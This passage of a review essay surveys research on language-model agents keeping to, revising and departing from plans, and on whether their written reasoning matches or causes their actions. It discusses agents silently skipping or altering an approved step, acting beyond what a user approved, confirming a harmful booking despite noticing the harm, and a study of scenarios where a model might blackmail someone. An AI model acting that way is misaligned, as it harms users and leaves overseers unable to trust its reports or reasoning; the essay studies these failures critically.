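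Suchman's evidence came from watching people use a photocopier with a built-in help system. In one session, two people wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The display showed an instruction to load all the originals, but they loaded only the first page, as older copiers required. The machine detected a document and moved to the next instruction, so they thought they had done the right thing. It then made four copies of page one. They put in page two while the display still showed the instruction to remove the originals. Each step in the machine's plan had a matching user action, but the users were carrying out a different procedure.

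Suchman's argument, applied to language-model agents, is a strong case against treating fidelity to a plan as a goal. An agent that plans before it acts writes its plan when it knows least about the task. If developers reward it for keeping to that plan, they reward it for ignoring what it learns later, or for writing plans too vague to break. But Suchman was explaining how people act, not advising them on whether to keep to their plans. She says her point matters for a science of action and not for practical purposes, and approving an agent's plan serves a practical purpose.

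### Why plans should resist change

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue for sticking to plans in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Deliberation takes time, during which the world may change, and an agent that weighed every option at every moment would get little done. Plans narrow the options it has to consider. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting, for example, can think about how to get there and ignore anything that would make them miss it. This works only if plans are fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reconsiders its plan has to weigh the excluded options again.

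Bratman and colleagues agree with Suchman that plans should leave things open. A person can plan to buy a book without deciding which card to pay with. Choosing the card later fills in the plan and does not depart from it.

They also accept that an agent must sometimes reconsider its plan. In their design, a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, and an override lets some of them through for consideration. Their example is Rosie, a robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. If she finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, she should reconsider, because turning it up is far cheaper than replacing the tube. If the old tube can be repaired, but repair is only slightly better than replacement, working this out may take more time than it saves.

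No override can get every case right, because Rosie can't know whether a change of plan will prove worthwhile until she has thought about it. If she is more cautious, she misses fewer good changes but wastes more time deliberating, and if she is bolder, the opposite happens.

### Commitment as a design choice

Researchers turned this account into belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions (what they have committed to doing). The designer has to decide when such an agent should give up an intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies. In the table, $I$ is the intention to bring about $\varphi$, $U$ means "until", and $\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ comes about in at least one possible future.

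| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | $I\;U\;\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)$ |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | $I\;U\;(\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\lor\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))$ |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals | $I\;U\;(\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\lor\neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))$ |

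Rao and Georgeff also assume that agents don't keep intentions forever. A blindly committed agent will then eventually believe that it has succeeded, but it actually succeeds only if its beliefs are true. Designers can also combine strategies, for example by making an agent open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how committed an agent should be to its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. Bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The cautious agents did worse when the world changed slowly, because they spent time rethinking plans that were still good. They could do better when it changed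 quickly, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

The advantage of boldness depends on how long planning takes. If planning took no time, a cautious agent could reconsider constantly and lose nothing. Language models can write a new plan in seconds, which weakens this argument for sticking to a plan, though each new plan still costs money.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured a related trade-off. Their aggressive agents guessed whatever they didn't know and planned all the way to the goal, while their conservative agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. Both solved a similar share of tasks. In a nine-room maze, aggressive agents that received statistics about the layout made about 40% fewer calls to the model, but they also attempted more actions that failed. Conservative agents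 never received the statistics, so the aggressive agents made fewer calls partly because they had better information. Some aggressive agents also treated the statistics almost as facts. A real agent doing this could take a destructive action based on a guess.

Reconsidering a plan more often doesn't necessarily help, even when planning takes little compute. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests an agent that works with a partner and replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations, which is close to the override that Bratman and colleagues had in mind. In one setting, this agent replanned 2 times per episode and earned slightly higher rewards than agents with other triggers, which replanned 43 to 169 times. Some of the other triggers did better in other settings, but none did so consistently.

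### Revising a plan without breaking it

A good reason to change a plan doesn't guarantee that the new plan will be better. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. A model learned about a constraint only when it proposed a plan that violated it. For instance, a model asked to remove the wrinkles from a suit might propose ironing, then learn that there is no iron at home or that the user is worried about very hot tools.

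GPT-5 did best, with an acceptable final plan in 67.75% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one in only 34.53%. It reached a plan that met all the constraints in 91% of tasks, but many of its plans would not have done the job well. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date.

Models also broke constraints they had already learned about. About 18% of tasks ended early because a model went two turns without encountering a new constraint, which usually meant it was repeating old violations. Liu, Qian and colleagues tried listing all the known constraints at every turn. This raised the share of plans that met the constraints, typically by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested.

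When models instead received criticism of a plan's quality, accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the share of plans that met the constraints fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The models apparently fixed the latest problem but broke something that had been fine. The agents in this test never carried out their plans, but in a real task, a revision like this could undo a safeguard the user had approved in the original plan.

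### A planned step that becomes harmful

Step 2 of the invented database migration was to check that the backup restores correctly. Suppose the agent first reads the restore tool's settings and finds that the tool will write to the live database. Running the check would erase every order customers have placed since the backup.

The step is still possible, so an agent with a blind or single-minded commitment to it would go ahead. An open-minded agent would drop it if its goals include keeping the live data. If it then completed the other four steps in order, it would score 0.86 on the SWE-agent study's compliance formula, while the agent that destroyed the orders would score 1.00. Its trace would also match that of an agent that forgot the check, except for one look at a settings file.

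The agent could instead restore the backup into a new database. This still tests the backup, but it puts a second copy of the customer data somewhere the user doesn't know about.

| Response | Effect on the task | What it means for the user who approved the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the check as planned | Destroys recent orders | Gets the approved step, but not the safety it was meant to provide |
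| Skips the check silently | Does no harm if the backup is sound | Wrongly believes that the backup has passed a test |
| Restores to a new database and reports it afterwards | Tests the backup | Knows what happened, but had no say about the extra copy |
| Asks, then restores to a new database | Tests the backup after a delay | Decides whether the extra copy is acceptable |

### Two standards for a departure

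If only task success matters, a departure from the plan should be judged by its result. Coding agents often fix bugs without following their instructions closely, and by this standard they do nothing wrong. But the standard rewards luck. Skipping the check that a backup can be restored looks harmless whenever the backup turns out to be sound. Luck averages out over thousands of benchmark runs, but a user with only one database could lose it in a single unlucky run.

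Someone who approved the plan also wants to know whether the agent announced the change and whether the change stayed within what they approved. A grading guide for coding agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) similarly treats a deviation as less serious if the agent asked before expanding its task, and as more serious if the agent never told the user. It is also lenient about assumptions on details that no reasonable user would care about.

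These questions are not enough if the overseer considers only the wording of the plan. Running the restore check exactly as written involves no unannounced change or unapproved step, yet it is the worst response in the table. The user approved the check assuming it wouldn't touch live data. Once the agent learns that it would, it can't reasonably treat the step as approved.

Users seem to complain much more about departures than about rigidity. Of the Reddit reports that Mittal and colleagues analysed, only 35 were about agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed, less than a twentieth of the number about departures from the expected course. Part of the gap may exist because users mistake rigidity for incompetence when an agent sticks to a bad plan.

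Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, puts both standards into one calculation. When a plan breaks, the agent can repair it or write a new one. A new plan may be better, but it usually changes more of the steps that other people are relying on. Let $\Delta$ be how much worse the repaired plan is than the new one, $c_R$ and $c_P$ the costs of repairing and replanning, and $D_R$ and $D_P$ the number of actions that each changes. Repair is the better choice when the cost to other people of each changed action is above

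$$\sigma^*=\frac{\Delta+c_R-c_P}{D_P-D_R}$$

Suppose the repaired plan is 3 units worse than a new plan, neither revision takes any effort, and a new plan would change eight actions while a repair would change two. The agent should repair the plan if each changed action causes other people a loss of more than $3/6=0.5$ units. If nobody relies on the plan and replanning takes no effort, the agent has no reason to keep it. So as planning takes less effort, the case for fidelity depends increasingly on the overseer and anyone else who relies on the plan. However, the formula doesn't specify how large their loss is, and it assigns the same loss to every changed action, whether the agent swaps two searches or empties a log.

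### Announcing changes and asking first

Requiring agents to announce changes largely meets both standards. The agent can still abandon a bad step, and the overseer gets an accurate record. A notice takes one sentence, but the user may see it too late to object, so the agent has to ask and wait before making changes that are irreversible or go beyond the approval.

An agent also can't announce a departure from its plan that it hasn't noticed. The two people at the photocopier didn't announce their departure because they thought they were following the instructions.

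How often an agent interrupts its user depends on what triggers a question. At the rates Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in real coding sessions, an agent that asked before abandoning a planned step would interrupt a typical user about twice per session. An agent that asked before every action that matched no step in its plan would interrupt more than 50 times, and users would tire of it, as they do of being prompted for every command. Both figures are rough estimates.

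*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists reducing repeated approval requests as an open problem. It suggests that an action should need no new approval if it stays within the scope of a decision the user has already made. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) works this way. A scientist approves the samples, the objective, the method and a budget once, and software checks each submission against those limits without asking again. A similar limit for the migration could forbid any write to the live database before step 4. It would have blocked the harmful restore check, even though the check was in the plan.

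Sun and colleagues built a system in which the agent asks about unresolved choices with serious consequences before doing any work that depends on them. The system reviews other significant changes before the agent reports its results. A review at that stage is early enough if the user can reverse the change, but too late if the change destroys data.

An agent may be able to continue some of its work while it waits for an answer. Tewari points out that a broken step affects only itself and the steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In the migration plan, the live migration and the final tests depend on the restore check, but the rehearsal on a copy does not, so the agent can ask about the restore and carry on with the rehearsal until the user answers.

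## From a stated next step to the action taken

An agent often states its next action just before taking it, so we can check whether the two match without looking at the rest of the plan. In the invented database migration, this check should flag the partial backup. It would pass the live migration, because the agent did what it had just announced, even though other steps came first in the plan. Agents also fail this check while still carrying out their plans, as when one taps the wrong button.

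### Four outcomes for a phone agent

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a phone from screenshots. At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and then outputs an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates. The test checks both the action the agent took and the action its reasoning implied against the benchmark's correct action.

| | The agent takes the correct action | The agent takes another action |
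|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning implies the correct action | Both right | Execution gap |
| Its reasoning implies another action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Let $r_n$ be the reasoning at step $n$, $f(r_n)$ the action it implies, $a_n$ the action the agent took and $a_n^*$ the correct one. Over $N$ steps, the two gap rates are

$$EG=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(r_n)=a_n^*,\ a_n\neq a_n^*],\qquad RG=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(r_n)\neq a_n^*,\ a_n=a_n^*]$$

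where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An action is correct only if both its type and its details match, though a tap can land slightly off the marked point.

Dong and colleagues ran six open models on three benchmarks. In this table, the first figure is the execution gap and the second is the reasoning gap, both as percentages of all steps.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
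|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 cases. It was largest on CAGUI, which uses Chinese apps, for models that had not been trained on such apps. Dong and colleagues think these models can work out what to do but struggle to carry it out on an unfamiliar screen. AgentCPM-GUI, which had been trained on Chinese apps, had a small execution gap on CAGUI but a reasoning gap of 8.1%. The researchers suggest that it learned shortcuts from screen to action that bypass its reasoning. Only an experiment that alters the reasoning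 could confirm this.

The effect of model size is unclear. Dong and colleagues compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that the execution and reasoning gaps both shrank as the models grew, and that the largest models still had execution gaps above 10%. But in their table the 7-billion versions have execution gaps of about 9%, so the two statements can't both be right. In the same table, GUI-Owl-32B has a smaller execution gap than GUI-Owl-7B on two benchmarks and a larger one on the third, while its reasoning gap is larger on two of the three.

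### Who decides what the reasoning implies

The function $f$ is itself a language model. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B to predict the action from the agent's reasoning, the screenshot and any history. The model needs the screenshot because a phrase like "the confirm button below" doesn't identify a target on its own.

To check this evaluator, Dong and colleagues sampled 1,800 steps, 200 for each combination of three models and three benchmarks. Two experts independently judged whether the reasoning in each step implied the correct action. The comparison used only the 1,431 steps on which both experts gave the same definite answer. The evaluator agreed with them on 86% of these steps overall, and on 77% to 94% depending on the combination. It probably does worse on the discarded steps, since people found those hard to judge.

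The evaluator's 14% error rate is a problem because most of the gaps are smaller than that. A step where both the reasoning and the action were wrong counts as an execution gap if the evaluator marks the reasoning correct, and a step where both were right counts as a reasoning gap if it marks the reasoning wrong. GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI has the largest execution gap in the table, at 21.8%, and one of the lowest evaluator accuracies, at 79%. The evaluator was trained on Chinese apps, so it may have found the right button from the screenshot even when the reasoning was vague, which would exaggerate the gap.

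The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI, is also one of the six agents under test. When it is given its own reasoning and the same screenshot, it may repeat its earlier action, which would make its execution gaps look smaller. Its low gaps on AITZ and CAGUI are therefore weak evidence that it is more consistent than the other agents.

Some of the gaps would also hardly matter to a user. In one example of a reasoning gap, an agent looking for podcasts in the New York Times app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner. It pressed the phone's own back button instead, which was the correct action according to the benchmark.

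### When the reasoning and the action are both wrong

The four-way test doesn't show whether the reasoning and the action agree when both are wrong. Suppose an agent should open the camera but says it will open the settings. The step counts as "both wrong" whether the agent then opens the settings, as it said it would, or opens the calendar instead.

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AITZ, either the reasoning or the action was wrong, but not both, on 16.5% of steps, and both were wrong on 29.2%. When both were wrong, the action may still have matched the reasoning, so the two could have disagreed on anywhere from 17% to 46% of steps.

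Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, avoid this problem by judging separately whether the stated step is right for the task, whether the action is valid, and whether the action carries out the stated step. They mainly aim to train agents to be more consistent, but they also measured a 9-billion-parameter model that had received only ordinary reinforcement learning on its actions. On AndroidControl, its actions matched its stated steps 83.7% of the time when it was given only the overall goal, and 86.4% when it was also given an instruction for the current step. These rates cover only steps from which a set of rules could extract a definite intention. If an agent names a button without giving its position, the rules may not detect that it tapped a different one.

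In one reported mismatch, an agent said it would tap a visible plus button but instead issued a command to launch an app. In another, an agent said it would swipe down but swiped up.

Cai and colleagues then took 23 opening steps on which the model had stated a valid next step but tried to launch an app. They gave the same model the same screenshot and its own earlier reasoning, and asked it only to continue with an action. It chose the correct action in 13 of the 23 cases, so the same stated step could lead the same model to a right or a wrong action.

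### The wrong button under the right plan

The agent that swiped in the wrong direction in *PACT* may still have been following its plan. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents that operate screens, distinguishes grounding errors from planning failures. In a grounding error, the agent intends the correct visible target and chooses a suitable type of action, but the action misses the target. Planning failures include following the wrong step of a plan and stopping too early.

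The single-step test and the strict rule for whole plans can score the same run differently. If an agent taps the wrong button, notices, goes back and taps the right one, the single-step test records an execution gap. The whole-plan rule treats the wrong tap and the return as extra actions and passes the run. Passing it is reasonable if the wrong button opened a menu, but much less so if it sent a payment.

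The phone benchmarks can't measure how often agents recover from a wrong action. In AndroidControl, the agent chooses an action for each recorded screenshot, and the next screenshot is the same whatever it chose. Even a small gap rate makes at least one wrong action likely in a long task, but whether the task fails depends on what the wrong actions do and whether the agent notices them. In one live desktop test by Cai and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to export a spreadsheet as a CSV file clicked PNG by mistake and continued until it reached its limit of 100 steps.

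### Separating the decision from the reasoning

Phone agents have to turn words into positions on a screen, but when the action is itself a word, agents almost always do what they just said they would. Wang (2026) tested this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with language models playing poker, where the possible actions are fold, check, call and raise.

Wang first used a program that searched the agents' free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. The extracted decision differed from the action 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But agents often mention an option only to reject it, and the program frequently picked the wrong one. When agents wrote their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Repeating a word from one line to the next is easy, so these low rates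 may be weak evidence about agents with more complicated actions.

The more serious failures occurred earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate run, Wang had the agent write down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand as a fraction of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one case, the agent estimated its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05, so it should have raised. Instead, it decided to call because its hand was only marginal, and then called.

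Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its rule in this way in 11.3% of decisions, nearly always by playing more cautiously than the rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. In a further test, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved its rate. Some of these departures may have been good poker decisions, since the rule was simple and ignored much of the game.

The same measurement problem affects *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning, but its final decision did not reflect it. Often the model had listed several treatments and then asked for more information or declined to choose. Mentioning a treatment does not commit the model to it, so these cases are closer to indecision than to saying one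 thing and doing another.

### The knowing-doing gap in a simple game

The knowing-doing gap is a model's failure to act on a correct conclusion it has stated or computed. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with a different unknown average reward. The player must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

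A standard method called the upper confidence bound gives each button a score that combines its average reward so far with a bonus for having few presses. In the version that the model wrote out, the score for button $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i=\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward, $n_i$ the number of presses so far and $t$ the total number of presses. The player then presses the button with the highest score. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the player must try every button at least once.

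Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if the right button had the highest score, which happened 87% of the time (89% in their appendix). They report that when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the right button in only 21% of cases and the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58%.

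The 21% and 58% may be shares of all decisions, not just those with correct reasoning, because the chart's caption describes the 87% as the sum of a row. In that case, when the model's reasoning was correct, it acted on it about 24% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, which doesn't exactly fit either reading. On either reading, the model did what its own calculation implied in at most about a quarter of cases.

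In their worked example, the model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores, but then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. The action followed the stated decision, as in Wang's poker example. The mistake came between the calculation and that decision, so someone who read only the model's last line would have seen no mismatch.

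The gap also seems to arise largely because the model seldom tries new options. When the software made it try every button first, its results came close to those of the standard method. Schmied and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made smaller models explore more. Gemma 2 is an old model family, so the 21% may not hold for current models.

### Noticing a problem and responding to it

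*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on a longer task. The agent manages stock for a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affect its costs, and the agent receives only noisy signs of them. Each week it must write down what it believes is happening before it can place an order.

A high cost could mean that the agent misread the situation or that it responded badly. To separate these, Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy that receives the same weekly observations as the agent. It keeps a probability for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. They also ran a simple rule that ignores the warning signs and always orders up to a fixed level. An agent's skill score places its cost $C$ between the two:

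$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

In one simulation, the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference policy \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, which gives Sonnet a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means the agent did worse than the simple rule, which ignored the signs.

| Model | Problems it named | Average skill | Ran short in weeks when it named a current problem | Ran short in problem weeks when it did not |
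|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models identified problems about equally well, usually in the week the problems began, but they incurred very different costs. In simulations with long port delays and rising demand, they ran short of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly identified a problem.

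That last figure overstates the gap. The models ran short more often in weeks when they named a problem than in weeks when they missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to fix. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The figure doesn't count overreactions. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

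The skill scores are better evidence, but they don't measure action alone. The reference policy uses the exact probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent can correctly report that a port is congested and still place a poor order because it lacks information about how long congestion tends to last.

These failures also differ from cases where an agent states one next step and takes another. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left and had reported that the port was congested. It wrote that it had 104 units in transit and that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline, so it ordered nothing. Its action matched its statement, but its plan relied on shipments that were stuck behind that congestion. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between stated beliefs and actions in games, where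 models earn less than they could by responding well to their own stated beliefs.

### Knowing when to use a tool

On some tasks, thinking before acting can nearly close the gap between what a model says and what it does. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some needed external tools, such as a source of live data, others needed them for only part of the work, and the rest needed none. In one run, the model had to say which tools the task required without using them. In a separate run, it was free to use them.

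They subtracted the share of tasks in which the model acted correctly but judged wrongly from the share in which it judged correctly but acted wrongly. A positive result means that the model's judgment was better than its behaviour. These are the results for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that thinks first:

| Tasks | Version | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Judged wrongly, acted correctly | Difference |
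|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed | Instruct | 43.87% | 1.29% | +42.58 |
| Tools needed | Thinking | 4.31% | 2.35% | +1.96 |
| Tools needed for part | Instruct | 3.80% | 8.15% | −4.35 |
| Tools needed for part | Thinking | 4.17% | 13.33% | −9.16 |
| No tools needed | Instruct | 1.76% | 38.94% | −37.18 |
| No tools needed | Thinking | 19.85% | 13.57% | +6.28 |

The fall from 42.58 to 1.96 points is a real improvement, because the thinking version rarely showed either kind of mismatch on those tasks. But the difference can also be small when a model fails often. On tasks that needed tools for only part of the work, the thinking version got both the judgment and the action wrong 80% of the time.

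Thinking sometimes increased the difference. On tasks that needed no tools, the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.55 points without thinking to 33.67 with it, because the model more often recognised that it needed no tool but still used one. DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks first, had a difference of 44.51 points on tasks that did need tools. Li and colleagues asked for the judgment in a separate run, so a mismatch means the model was inconsistent across two prompts. It may not have written the correct judgment in the run where it acted wrongly.

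*SEAM* (2026) reports runs in which an agent made the correct judgment and then took the wrong action. It tested agents on computer tasks, such as making a booking, in which a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. In runs without thinking, agents never mentioned the fact in 98.8% of the cases that ended in harm. In runs with thinking, agents connected the fact to the booking in their reasoning and still confirmed the booking.

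## Whether written reasoning causes the action

If an agent's action contradicts its written reasoning, the reasoning didn't determine the action. If they match, it is harder to tell whether the reasoning caused the action. An agent that writes "I will run the tests" and then runs them may have done so because it wrote that sentence, or the model may have already decided to run them, and that decision led to both the sentence and the action. Devstral-small, for example, went through much the same phases whether or not Liu and colleagues gave it a plan.

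Whether an agent's written reasoning causes its actions matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning. For example, a user who corrects a step in an agent's plan expects the agent to behave differently afterwards, but it will do so only if its actions depend on the text of the plan.

### Decisions made before the reasoning starts

Some models seem to decide early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the decision. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.90 on both benchmarks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

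They then added a vector to the activations that pushed the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. A vector from an unrelated task flipped none. The written reasoning often supported the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally declined, but with the vector added it justified setting the volume to 100 and did so.

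The written reasoning may still have influenced the decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the models wrote, so it could have changed the text, which could then have changed the decision. When one of the models answered without reasoning, the vector flipped fewer decisions (29% instead of 62% in one comparison). We would expect this if part of the effect passed through the text, but reasoning also made the outputs longer, which gave the vector more chances to affect the decision.

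Other models seem to decide later. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested an assistant that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. A probe on its activations before the reasoning scored 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier given only the conversation text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98, but it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes had some success predicting one reasoning model's answer in advance, but steering seldom changed the answer.

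### Tests that change the reasoning

To find out whether the text matters, researchers have to change it and leave everything else alone. Let $h$ be the history the model has received and $r$ its reasoning. The model picks its action from $\pi(a \mid h, r)$. In an ordinary run $r$ is a product of $h$, so an observer can't tell which of the two the action depends on. An experimenter can separate them by giving the model reasoning that it would not have written for that history. Researchers do this in several ways:

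- They swap in reasoning that the model wrote for a different situation.
- They edit one statement. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step with one that contradicts it and lets the model rewrite everything that follows. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns a checklist into a decision, so each edit has one correct consequence.
- They cut the reasoning short and make the model act at once.
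- They replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots of the same length.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reverses the usual order by having the model act first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have influenced the action.

Testing a model by cutting its reasoning short can exaggerate how much the reasoning influences its actions. In Mendi and Bent's study, cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with filler changed even more. Without proper reasoning, the model defaulted to speaking almost every time, so the damaged format caused much of the change. After accounting for this, Mendi and Bent found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect.

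Tests that edit a model's written reasoning can understate how much it influences the model's actions, so an edit with no effect is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter. *Thought Branches* (2025) covers scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Edits that used sentences written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on how often it did so. Edits that used alternatives the model generated itself had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

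### The file-moving experiment

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran swap tests on agents that manage files. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. A background job occasionally locks or unlocks a random file and reports which file it changed but not the file's new state, so the agent has to work that out from the history. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can act with or without reasoning first.

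In tests on 400 saved histories per model, written reasoning cut the share of attempted file moves and deletions that broke the rule from 49% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Dots of the same length as the reasoning barely changed the rates, and an accurate table of which files were locked lowered them only to 32% and 16%.

For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a particular file was locked, with 114 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 104 for Qwen3.5-9B. With its own reasoning for each history, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 pairs when it was unlocked and in none when it was locked. They then gave the model the locked history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one, and it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 pairs when it was unlocked and in 41 after the swap.

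The agent moved the file in only 43 of 114 pairs, but the same reasoning had led to a move in only 45 when the file really was unlocked. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the agent's decision in at most two pairs, even though the correct history was in the prompt the whole time.

In a harder version, the background job changes the file once before the decision, so the file's current state is the opposite of the one that first appears in the history. The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

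| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

There were 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's totals also follow the reasoning. With either history, it moved the file 12 times when given the reasoning written for the unlocked file and 7 times when given the other reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi treat this model as an exception because swapping the reasoning changed little. The swap had little effect because the model's reasoning seldom led it to move the file.

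Some parts of the text affected the action more than others. When Mouseli and Moayedi returned to the simpler pairs and edited only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked, the agent's move changed in just one pair. They infer that the action follows the conclusions and plan in the reasoning more than the facts behind them. This is plausible, but the edit also made the text contradict itself, and artificial edits often have little effect. Letting the model rewrite everything after the edited statement, as in *Project Ariadne*, would help separate the two explanations. Either way, someone who corrects a wrong fact in finished reasoning shouldn't expect the action to change unless they also correct the conclusion.

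The swaps also don't show where the reasoning came from. A model could choose an action early, write reasoning to justify it, and then act on that reasoning, in which case the text would be both a rationalisation and a cause of the action.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how a decision forms during reasoning. Their agent, running on the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They used probes to estimate its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate how much it valued each state, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that best explain its choices.

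The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own beliefs:

$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

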